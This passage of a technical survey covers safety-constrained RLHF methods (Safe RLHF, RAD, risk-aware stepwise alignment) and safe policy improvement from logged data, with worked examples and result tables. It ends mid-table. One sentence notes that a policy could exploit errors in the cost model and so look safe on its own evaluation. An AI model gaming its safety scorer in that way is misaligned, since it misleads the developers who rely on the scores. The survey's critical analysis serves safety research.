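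*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) describes a problem it calls safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones. If a policy gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5, they average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. If the reference policy's costs were both −2, a dominance requirement would reject this policy because its worst cost is higher than the reference's. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had an average cost below the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

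Later methods apply the limit on average cost differently, but they still let safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the limit holds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights.

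### What RAD constrains

Because low costs are good, a learned policy dominates the reference on cost if each quantile of its costs is at or below the reference's. Two quantities describe how the distributions differ:

gain = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(p) − Q_new(p), 0) dp

shortfall = ∫₀¹ max(Q_new(p) − Q_ref(p), 0) dp

The gain is the total area where the learned policy's costs are lower, and the shortfall is the total area where they are higher. Dominance holds when the shortfall is zero. RAD instead maximises average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while requiring the gain to be at least a threshold κ, but it sets no limit on the shortfall.

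The table shows how a policy can pass with κ = 10 while its worst responses become more harmful. Each policy has five equally likely costs, sorted from lowest to highest.

| | Reference's cost | Learned policy's cost | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Highest | 10 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
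| Average | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The gain is 16, so the policy passes, although its worst cost has risen from 10 to 60. If the worst cost were 200, the gain would still be 16, but the average cost would rise from 10 to 32. Under Müller and Wiesel's relaxed form of dominance, the policy in the table would pass only if γ were at least 10/16, or about 0.63, which is more than twice the minimum for candidate A.

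RAD's basic constraint is even weaker than a matching limit on the average. The fall in average cost, which is 6 in the table, equals the gain minus the shortfall. A policy that lowers the average by κ must therefore have a gain of at least κ, but a policy with a gain of κ may lower the average by less or even raise it. Safe RLHF with a limit of 0, which is 10 below the reference's average, would reject the policy in the table because its average cost is 4.

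Peng and colleagues avoid this kind of offsetting by penalising the average of max(cost, 0), so safe responses count as zero and can't cancel unsafe ones. In the table, this average is 10 for the reference policy and 12 for the learned policy. It would be 40 if the worst cost were 200.

RAD's threshold also removes the fallback that weak dominance provides, which is to keep the reference policy. The reference has a gain of zero over itself, so it fails any positive threshold. If training can't reach the threshold, the developer has no policy known to meet it.

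### How training increases the gain

At each training step, RAD scores responses sampled from the learned policy, estimates the quantiles of their costs, and compares these with quantiles estimated from the reference policy's responses. By the sorting result behind AOT, the gain equals the lowest average of max(reference cost − learned cost, 0) over all ways of pairing the two samples.

RAD solves a smoothed version of this matching problem. It allows each sample to be split among several partners, and adds a bonus for spreading the matches out. A parameter χ controls the size of the bonus. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution in three steps:

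1. Give every possible pair a weight of exp(−c/χ), where c is the cost of matching that pair.
2. Rescale the rows of this table of weights so that each learned sample has the right total, then rescale the columns to do the same for the reference samples.
3. Repeat the rescaling until both sets of totals are right.

Suppose the learned policy's costs are 0 and 4 and the reference's are 2 and 6. Pairing them in sorted order gives an average of 2, and the other pairing gives 3. With χ = 1, the smoothed solution puts 73% of the weight on the sorted pairs. With χ = 0.01, the value in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, it puts almost all of the weight there, so sorting would have given nearly the same answer.

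The next step turns the comparison into a score for each response. Without smoothing, a response receives a bonus of λ times a share of the quantiles. That share counts the quantiles at which the learned policy's cost is below the reference's and at least as high as the response's own cost. In the table above, the bonuses are:

| Cost of the response | Bonus |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.8 λ |
| 0 | 0.4 λ |
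| 60 | 0 |

RAD adds this bonus to the response's reward and trains the policy with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one's score as the baseline for the other. Training therefore tends to make the response with a cost of 60 less likely, unless it is helpful enough to compensate. But responses with costs of 1 and 1,000 would also get a bonus of 0, so the constraint does not discourage the most harmful responses any more than it discourages one with a cost of 1.

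RAD uses an approximation that further reduces the influence of the tail. The exact calculation divides each quantile's effect by the probability density of costs at that point, but RAD omits this division because the density is unknown. If costs follow a bell curve, the density at the median is about 15 times the density at the 99th percentile, so the omission gives the 99th percentile about one-fifteenth of the weight it should have relative to the median.

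As in Safe RLHF, λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy satisfies it. Training therefore puts less weight on reducing harm scores when the gain exceeds κ, even if a large shortfall remains.

### Weighting the quantiles

Developers who care most about severe harm can give more weight to the upper quantiles of cost. Weighting quantiles in this way corresponds to a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

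risk = ∫₀¹ w(p) Q(p) dp

The weights w(p) are never negative, never decrease as costs get worse, and integrate to 1. The table lists some of the weight functions Chittepu and colleagues tested.

| Risk measure | Weight w(p) | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | All quantiles count equally |
| CVaR | 10 if p ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 | Only the worst tenth counts |
| Linear | 2p | Weight rises steadily |
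| Power | 3p² | Weight rises faster towards the worst costs |
| Exponential | 3e^(3p) / (e³ − 1) | The worst cost has about 20 times the weight of the lowest |

They also tested a weighting based on the Wang transform, a rule from insurance pricing, and another concentrated around the 90th percentile. A single quantile of this kind is called value at risk (VaR), which is not a spectral risk measure because its weight falls to zero beyond the chosen quantile.

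If we apply the same weights to the gain and the shortfall, their difference equals the fall in the corresponding risk measure. Chittepu and colleagues use this identity to prove that a weighted gain of at least κ lowers the risk measure by at least

κ − weighted shortfall

The full improvement of κ is therefore guaranteed only if the weighted shortfall is zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the shortfall typically shrinks during training and approaches zero near the end. This is plausible, since training favours low-cost responses, but the constraint doesn't ensure it. Their results table gives only the gain minus the shortfall, so readers can't tell how small the shortfall became.

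Putting weights on the tail reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The policy with costs of −20, −20, 0, 0 and 60 would fail if only the worst fifth counted, because its gain there is zero. But a policy with costs of −20 four times and 60 once would pass with κ = 10 if the weights covered the worst two fifths. Its gains there would be 30 and 0, for a weighted gain of 15, but its average cost there would have doubled from 10 to 20.

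An implementer can close this gap by limiting the shortfall as well as requiring a gain. If only the tail matters, they can limit the risk measure itself. For CVaR, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + average of max(cost − η, 0) / (1 − b) }

where the worst fraction is 1 − b, and the best η is the quantile at b. Over the worst fifth, this gives 60 for the policy in the first table, so a limit at the reference's value of 10 would reject it.

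*Quantile-Guided Alignment* (Wang, Du et al., 2025) instead lets developers specify the improvement they want at any quantile, for one or several rewards. However, a target for the 99th percentile of harm doesn't limit how bad the worst 1% of responses can be.

### Results compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails data. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, because the reference's average cost was about zero. With these settings, the unweighted RAD constraint is weaker than Safe RLHF's, as shown above.

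The table compares each version of RAD with Safe RLHF. The share of safe responses is measured on prompts from the BeaverTails test set, where 55% of the reference policy's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's were safe. The next two columns give the gain minus the shortfall over Safe RLHF, so positive numbers mean lower harm scores for RAD. The last column covers HarmBench, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

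| Weighting | Safe responses | Difference, equal weights | Difference, own weights | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
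| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

Four of the seven versions gave a clearly higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The linear version's lead was smaller than its variation between seeds, and the uniform and VaR versions averaged lower than Safe RLHF.

The same cost model guided training and scored these responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would look safe on this test. The meaning of "safe" also depends on how Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model. They describe the standard loss for comparisons, but also say they followed Dai and colleagues' procedure, which adds safety labels. Without those labels, a cost of zero would not reliably separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

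The two difference columns show changes in risk measures, up to a scaling factor that depends on the weights. With equal weights, the difference reflects the change in average cost. A negative value rules dominance out, but a positive value doesn't establish it, because a large gain in one part of the distribution can outweigh a shortfall in another. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average cost over its worst tenth, so on these estimates neither policy dominates the other.

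Every version of RAD reduced both the average cost and its own weighted measure relative to the reference. Safe RLHF reduced the average cost by about as much as the best versions of RAD. These results are consistent with dominance over the reference but don't establish it.

The safest version was also less helpful. When scored by the trained reward model, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness less than half the time, while the other four were about level with it. The Wang, power and exponential versions therefore had the best combination of safety and helpfulness on the BeaverTails test, with 96% safe responses and no clear loss of helpfulness.

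HarmBench provides stronger evidence of safety because its judge and prompts were not used in training. The power and exponential versions had the clearest advantages over Safe RLHF; their win rates exceeded their loss rates by about 10 and 8 percentage points. The CVaR, VaR and linear versions also won more often than they lost, but their results varied too much between seeds to be strong evidence. The uniform and Wang versions lost slightly more often than they won.

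Against the reference, the uniform version won 67.1% of HarmBench comparisons and lost 25.1%, while Safe RLHF won 68.1% and lost only 11.5%. The uniform version counts every quantile equally, which makes it the closest to a plain dominance objective, and it did no better than a limit on average cost on any of these tests. RAD's advantages appeared when the weights emphasised the worst costs.

Even those advantages may not come entirely from the constraint. The Safe RLHF runs used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, with an additional network that estimates future costs and rewards. This also explains why they needed four GPUs while RAD needed two. A fairer test would use the same algorithm for both constraints and include a version that limits CVaR directly.

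### Controlling risk at every token

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) controls the tail by applying a risk measure at each token instead of comparing the costs of complete responses. Its method, RSA, builds on *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, using simple methods such as DPO.

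RSA adds a term to the DPO loss that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move during training, with extra weight on large changes. One version does this with CVaR and another with an exponential weighting. In practice, Zhang and colleagues train a very cautious model with a large fixed λ, rather than adjusting λ during training, and then average its weights with those of the helpful model.

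*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) points out that risk measured token by token does not depend only on the distribution of total costs. Suppose a response's total cost is 0 with probability one quarter, 4 with probability one half and 8 with probability one quarter. If a single token determines the cost, the average over the worst half is 6. If two tokens each independently add 0 or 4 with equal probability, the distribution of total costs is the same, but averaging over the worst half at each token counts both additions as 4 and gives a risk of 8. A policy can therefore match or dominate the reference on total cost and still have a higher risk by this measure.

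Zhang and colleagues report that RSA gives a better balance of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF or Wachi and colleagues' method. They also tested whether the models could recognise unsafe behaviour in conversations containing injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in the text. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Unsafe cases recognised | Safe cases recognised |
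|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 40% |
| Wachi and colleagues' method | 83% | 23% |
| RSA with exponential weighting | 91% | 31% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81% | 49% |

The CVaR version raised far fewer false alarms than Wachi and colleagues' method while recognising almost as many unsafe cases. But recognising unsafe behaviour doesn't show that a model produces fewer harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues tested the models' own responses to 83 adversarial prompts and found that RSA's safety scores varied less than those of the other methods. They interpret this as control of rare, severe harm, but with one response to each prompt, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses would have only an 8% chance of appearing in the test.

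## Improving on a baseline from logged data

Many developers cannot sample from a new policy before they deploy it, because a bad policy could injure a patient or damage a machine. They only have logs of what an existing policy did. The usual guarantee in this setting is safe policy improvement, which concerns the average return ρ of each policy:

Pr[ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the tolerated loss, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and the probability is over the dataset. If 100 hospitals each collected their own logs and applied a method with δ = 0.05, on average at most five would get a policy that falls more than ζ below the baseline.

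A learned policy's return depends on luck in the data, as when a bad action happens to look good in the logs, and on luck in the episode, since even a fully understood policy does better in some episodes than in others. Safe policy improvement controls the first kind of luck through δ but averages over the second. Papers on the subject often report a "1%-CVaR", which is easy to misread. It measures luck in the data, because it is the average over the worst 1% of training runs, each with its own dataset, and each run's score is already an average over episodes.

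### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A simple way to learn from logs is to estimate how the environment behaves and compute the best policy for that estimate. The resulting policy can perform very badly because the baseline takes some actions very rarely. Even large logs may contain such an action only once or twice, and the computed policy may rely on it because it happened to turn out well.

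Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the new policy depart from the baseline only where there are enough observations. Their method has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action appears in the logs, and mark pairs that appear fewer than k times as uncertain.
2. Give each uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does.
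3. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows the result in one state with k = 10.

| Action | Observations | Estimated value | Baseline | New policy | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
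| 2 | 80 | 6 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Action 3 looks best, but six observations are too few to justify taking it more often. The looser version can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It has no safety proof, although it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

In the main experiment, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid on which a quarter of its moves went in the wrong direction. The baseline's average return was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the training on 100,000 random datasets. The best policy for the estimated environment improved on the baseline on average, but it was fairly often catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The looser version of bootstrapping stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The original version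 did too, except that it fell slightly below the baseline when k was low and there were only ten recorded episodes.

The benefit of bootstrapping depends on how good the baseline is. On random environments with a poor baseline, ignoring the uncertainty worked well, and bootstrapping was too cautious when data were scarce. With a baseline close to optimal, only the two bootstrapping methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs, and even they could perform somewhat worse than the baseline, as the tolerance ζ allows.

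### How much data the guarantee needs

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove safe policy improvement with

ζ = 4VH √[(2/k) log(2m2ⁿ/δ)] − predicted gain

where n is the number of states, m is the number of state-action pairs and V is the largest possible size of a return. As before, H is 1/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. The predicted gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated environment. Raising k shrinks the first term, but it also makes the new policy copy the baseline more often, which leaves less to gain.

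Scholl and colleagues calculated what this means for a small benchmark in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The task has 25 states and five actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with 95% confidence, k would have to be 1,832,114, and the method would then return the baseline unless the logs contained far more than ten million steps. In practice, k = 7 worked best. Because ζ is inversely proportional to the square root of k, the same formula at k = 7 only bounds the loss at more than 4,000. The loss can't exceed 80 in this task, so the proof guarantees nothing at the setting that performed best.

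Scholl and colleagues also tested two methods with less demanding guarantees. One is a corrected form of softer bootstrapping. The other subtracts a penalty from the value of uncertain actions, but its guarantee assumes that errors in the estimated values are normally distributed. The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of runs, followed by the guaranteed return. The baseline's average return was 29.5.

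| Recorded steps | Softer bootstrapping, corrected | Penalty for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 (guaranteed 21.5) | 29.7 (guaranteed 25.2) |
| 100,000 | 30.9 (guaranteed 21.5) | 30.1 (guaranteed 29.5) |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 (guaranteed 21.5) | 38.0 (guaranteed 37.6) |

A guaranteed return of 21.5 is only slightly better than the 20.7 that a policy choosing actions at random achieves. The guarantees held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests they are looser than necessary.

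More recently, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) try to get more out of the same logs in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. They pool observations from state-action pairs that are known to share the same transition probabilities. If every square of an icy grid is equally slippery, eight visits to each of 25 squares count as 200 observations of slipping. They also remove an action if its best possible return is below what the agent can guarantee by acting differently. Avoiding such an action helps in every episode, so removing it can't violate dominance.

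Each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some environments and had no effect in others. But pooling lets one wrong estimate affect many states, and the worst runs sometimes fell further below the baseline. Raising k from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this problem in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantees remained weak, with an allowed loss of about 2,895 in a taxi simulation at k = 200.

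Engelen and colleagues also restate a newer bound on k whose logarithm contains the square of the number of states instead of 2ⁿ. The newer bound would reduce the required k by only about 43% for the boat task, but the reduction grows quickly with the number of states.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

Another approach considers every model of the environment consistent with the data. In these models, the transition probabilities for each state-action pair may differ from their estimates by a limited amount, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The standard test accepts a new policy if its lowest average return under any of these models is at least as high as the baseline's highest. But the lowest and highest returns may come from different models, and only one model can be true.

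Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare the two policies within each model instead. They look for the policy that maximises

min over models of [ρ(new policy) − ρ(baseline)]

In one example, the baseline and the new policy take the same action in an uncertain state, where the outcome is worth either 10 or −10. The new policy also gains an extra point earlier.

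| Model | New policy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Bad outcome | −9 | −10 | +1 |

The standard test compares the new policy's −9 with the baseline's 10 and rejects it, although the new policy is better by one point in either case. The baseline would fail this test even against itself. Comparing the two policies within each model cancels the uncertainty they share. It also keeps the baseline available as a fallback, because the baseline's difference from itself is zero in every model.

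This objective is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An algorithm can find the model that minimizes a single policy's return by working backwards through the states and picking the least favourable transition probabilities in each. This method does not work for the difference between two policies' returns, because a change that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the baseline's. Whether the change narrows the new policy's lead depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transition probabilities chosen in other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that even when the new policy is fixed, finding the model that minimizes its lead is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true.

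The best solution may also have to choose at random. Suppose one change to the baseline gains a point only in the first of two models, and another gains a point only in the second. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average gain of half a point in either model.

The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every model. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this, which is reasonable when the baseline always takes the same action in a state, since the logs then contain many examples of that action. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the algorithm treats the effects of all actions as known and ignores all uncertainty.

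In simulations of customer management and battery energy trading, the algorithm improved on the baseline more than standard methods did when data were scarce. These results are averages over 40 runs for customer management and five for energy trading, too few to show how the algorithm performs on unlucky datasets.

### What a guarantee on the average leaves open

Suppose the baseline always returns 5, and a new policy returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The new policy's average return is 8, so it counts as a safe improvement even with ζ = 0. But the worst fifth of its episodes average 0, compared with 5 for the baseline, so it fails both first-order and second-order dominance.

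More data does not help, because with many observations of both options, baseline bootstrapping puts all its probability on the gamble. If it did so on every dataset, the "1%-CVaR" over training runs would be 8, which would look like excellent worst-case performance.

A distributional guarantee would cover both kinds of chance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, it would require

Q_new(p) ≥ Q_baseline(p) − ζ   for every p between 0 and 1

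All the inequalities must hold simultaneously on the same dataset. If they do, the new policy dominates a copy of the baseline with every return lowered by ζ, and when ζ = 0 it dominates the baseline itself. The gamble would meet this condition only if ζ were at least 5. Integrating the inequalities over p gives the ordinary guarantee on average return, so the distributional guarantee is strictly stronger.

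A developer who cares only about bad outcomes could impose the inequality only for small p, or require that CVaR at a chosen level falls by at most ζ. This is difficult to do for rare outcomes. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds one distribution's CVaR using another's when their cumulative distributions differ by at most a known amount. The bounds are informative in both directions only if the tail fraction is larger than that amount. If an estimated distribution could be wrong by 0.05, such bounds are of little use for the worst 1% of episodes.

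### Learning lower bounds on quantiles

*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduced CODAC, which learns cautious estimates of the whole return distribution. CODAC extends the method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns cautious estimates of average returns and has a safe policy improvement guarantee for the average.

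For each state and action, CODAC learns the quantiles of the return that follows. Each update combines the recorded reward with the estimated returns from the next state, then subtracts a penalty from every quantile. If the estimated quantiles are 3, 6 and 9 and the penalty is 2, they become 1, 4 and 7. The penalty is larger for actions that the policy in training is likely to choose but the logs rarely contain. The policy can then be trained to maximise either the average of all the quantiles or the average of the lowest ones, which is a cautious estimate of CVaR.

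Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned quantiles are lower bounds on the true ones at every p, provided that the penalty for each pair is at least

(1/b) √[(5n/N) log(4m/δ)]

where N is the number of times the pair appears in the logs. The constant b is a minimum density: the return distribution must have at least this density everywhere in its possible range. That assumption excludes the gamble above, which never returns anything between 0 and 10. It also excludes a policy with a rare disaster far below its ordinary returns, which is the case where a bound on the tail would matter most.

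Even when the assumption holds, the bound needs a lot of data. The density must integrate to 1, so 1/b is at least the width of the range of possible returns. The method also subtracts the penalty at every step, which multiplies its total effect by H. With 50 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.05, each state-action pair would need about 970,000 observations before the total deduction was smaller than the range of returns.

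The proof also assumes a finite environment and exact quantile functions, whereas the practical algorithm uses neural networks. The proof requires a positive penalty for every state-action pair, but the practical penalty raises the quantiles of recorded actions and lowers those of the policy's preferred actions. The algorithm's estimates may therefore be too high for actions that are common in the data.

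### Results in 2021

Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on two simulated robots that had to reach a goal near a risky region, where they occasionally received a large penalty. The logs came from training an agent that ignored risk. The table gives returns over 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs. CVaR here is the average return in the worst ten episodes, so it measures the effect of chance within an episode.

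| | Point robot: mean | Median | CVaR | Ant robot: mean | Median | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that produced the logs | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | −866 | −833 | −1,423 |
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.7 | −456 | −433 | −687 |
| CODAC, maximising the mean | −8.60 | −4.05 | −52.0 | −433 | −395 | −847 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.4 | −968 | −859 | −1,887 |

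The version that maximised CVaR had by far the best tail in both tasks. With the point robot, it never entered the risky region, although the logs contained no examples of this. But its median return was lower than the logging agent's, so on these estimates it does not dominate that agent. With the ant robot, all three measures improved, which is consistent with dominance but doesn't establish it.

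Optimising CVaR did not always improve the worst outcomes. On one dataset for a simulated walking robot, the average return in the worst tenth of episodes was 902 with the CVaR version, 1,159 with the mean-maximising version and 1,344 with conservative Q-learning. Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier and make training unstable.

The learned values were below the measured returns on average, as the theory predicts, but sometimes by a wide margin. In another test with the walking robot, the estimated average return was 39.7 and the measured average was 370. Ma and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty by running policies in the environment, which a developer with only logs cannot do.

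### From lower bounds to a claim of dominance

CODAC never compares its policy with the baseline. To claim dominance, the implementer has to combine the bounds for separate states and actions into one distribution of returns for the whole policy, weighted by how often episodes begin in each state. They also need upper bounds on the baseline's quantiles, which they can estimate from the returns of logged episodes. The lower bound for the new policy must then be at least as high as the upper bound for the baseline at every quantile level p. If the two sets of bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the claim holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

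Both sets of bounds must describe the same return. CODAC's theory uses discounted returns, while many logs record undiscounted totals. The theorem also covers a fixed policy, but training picks a policy that looks good on the same data used to compute the bounds. The bounds therefore have to hold for every policy that training might have chosen, or the implementer has to check the final policy on fresh data.

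A policy that truly dominates the reference may still fail this test. Candidate B in the first section ties with the reference at two of its five quantiles. If the lower bounds on B are 0.5 too low and the upper bounds on the reference are 0.5 too high, B appears worse by 1 at each tie and could pass only with a tolerance of at least 1. Comparing the quantiles of both policies within the same model, as Petrik and colleagues do with averages, would remove some of this excess caution, but finding the worst model would probably be at least as difficult.

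### Few guarantees for the tail

Two searches of the preprint literature found no method that learns from logs and guarantees, with high probability, that CVaR or the quantiles of the return will be no lower than the baseline's. Such a method may exist, but an implementer should not assume that an available "safe" method provides this guarantee. Several methods come close:

- *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) bounds the CVaR of a new policy's costs using data from another policy. The bound is accurate when the policies are similar, but it does not guarantee an improvement over a baseline.
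- *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) limits how far a learner falls short of the best possible CVaR over the course of training. The learner has to interact with the environment.
- *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) improves a policy's results at a pessimistic quantile, but the uncertainty concerns which reward is correct, not how an episode turns out.

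*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee on averages. It proves that its method can match or improve on any reference policy's average reward while keeping average cost at the same level. The data must cover the policy used for comparison but not every possible policy, which would require logs of every dangerous action. The method also works with large state spaces, whereas *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that classic safe policy improvement is unsuited to them because its bounds must hold for all state-action pairs. But because the guarantee covers only averages, it would still allow the gamble from the earlier example as long as the average cost did not rise.

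### Adding a shield

If developers can list the states to avoid, they can limit some bad episodes directly with the shield from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The shield pessimistically estimates each action's risk of leading to those states, assuming the safest possible choices afterward. It removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold from the baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions. Baseline bootstrapping then uses the shielded policy as its baseline.

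On four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs each, shielding improved both average results and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The effect was largest in a maze with moving ghosts, where, at every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

The risk over a whole episode can exceed the shield's threshold, because the shield does not account for risks the policy has already taken. With a threshold of 20%, a policy could take three separate actions that each carry a risk of almost 20%, and enter an unsafe state in nearly half of all episodes. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline. If removing risky actions lowers the baseline's returns, the final policy can satisfy the guarantee and still do worse than the original baseline.

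## Accepting only updates that dominate the current policy

A developer who can run a new policy, in a simulator or under supervision, can measure its returns directly instead of predicting them from old logs. They can then reject any update whose returns don't stochastically dominate the reference's. The reference can be a fixed benchmark or the current policy, which changes each time the developer accepts an update.

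### A fixed benchmark

Haskell and Jain's method maximises a per-step reward r, such as profit, while holding the long-run distribution of a second score z, such as safety, to a fixed benchmark Y. For every threshold t, it requires

average of max(t − z, 0) ≤ average of max(t − Y, 0)

Each side of the condition is an average shortfall below t, and second-order dominance holds exactly when the condition holds at every t. If Y takes only a few values, checking t at those values is enough.

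The problem is a linear program in the long-run shares of steps spent in each state-action pair, because the average reward and every average shortfall are weighted sums of these shares. The shares must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. With 100 states, five actions and 20 benchmark values, this gives 500 non-negative unknowns and 121 linear constraints, a small problem for standard software. The resulting policy picks each action in proportion to its share within the current state.

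Suppose a machine can run at three speeds, and the benchmark scores 10 for safety 90% of the time and 0 otherwise.

| Speed | Profit | Safety score | Shortfall below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Normal | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Fast | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The benchmark's average shortfall below 10 is 1. The most profitable policy that meets the constraint runs slowly half the time and normally half the time, and earns an average profit of 2. First-order dominance would require a score of 10 at least 90% of the time. The most profitable policy would then run fast the other 10% of the time, earning an average profit of 1.5 and scoring 0 as often as the benchmark. In this example, the weaker requirement therefore gives more profit and no scores of 0.

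Solving the linear program also produces a utility function u, and the best policy is optimal for the reward r + u(z) at each step. In the example, u subtracts one unit of profit for each point of safety below 10. Slow and normal running are then both worth 1 and fast running is worth −4, so the policy can mix slow and normal running. An implementer can read from u how much profit the policy gives up for safety under the constraint.

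This method requires known transition probabilities, so it plans in a model instead of learning by trial and error. It also constrains the distribution of scores per step, not of totals per episode. Suppose one policy alternates between scores of 0 and 1, while another scores 0 at every step on half of its days and 1 at every step on the other half. Both have the same distribution over steps, but over a ten-step day the first always totals 5 and the second totals 0 or 10. Haskell and Jain's version for discounted rewards also adds up shortfalls step by step, so it does not constrain the distribution of returns either. They cite earlier work that limited the CVaR of total cost and argued that this kind of linear programming does not apply there.

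### Using the current policy as the reference

The algorithm in *Beyond Expectations* compares the returns of whole episodes and needs no model of the environment. Cen and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their main version uses second-order dominance and measures

gap = max over t of [candidate's average shortfall below t − current policy's average shortfall below t]

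for thresholds t between two limits, a and b. A negative gap means that the candidate has a smaller average shortfall at every threshold in that range. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy and start the candidate from the same parameters.
2. Run N episodes with each policy and record their returns.
3. Find the threshold where the comparison is worst for the candidate. This identifies the utility function, among those the test covers, under which the candidate compares worst.
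4. Penalise each candidate episode by its shortfall below that threshold, and take a gradient step that makes heavily penalised episodes less likely.
5. If the measured gap is now at most −ε/2, where ε is a chosen margin, make the candidate the current policy and start again. Otherwise, return to step 2.
6. If no candidate passes within a set number of steps, stop and return the current policy.

Suppose four episodes with the current policy return 0, 6, 6 and 8, and four with the candidate return 2, 4, 8 and 10.

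| Threshold | Current policy's average shortfall | Candidate's average shortfall | Difference |
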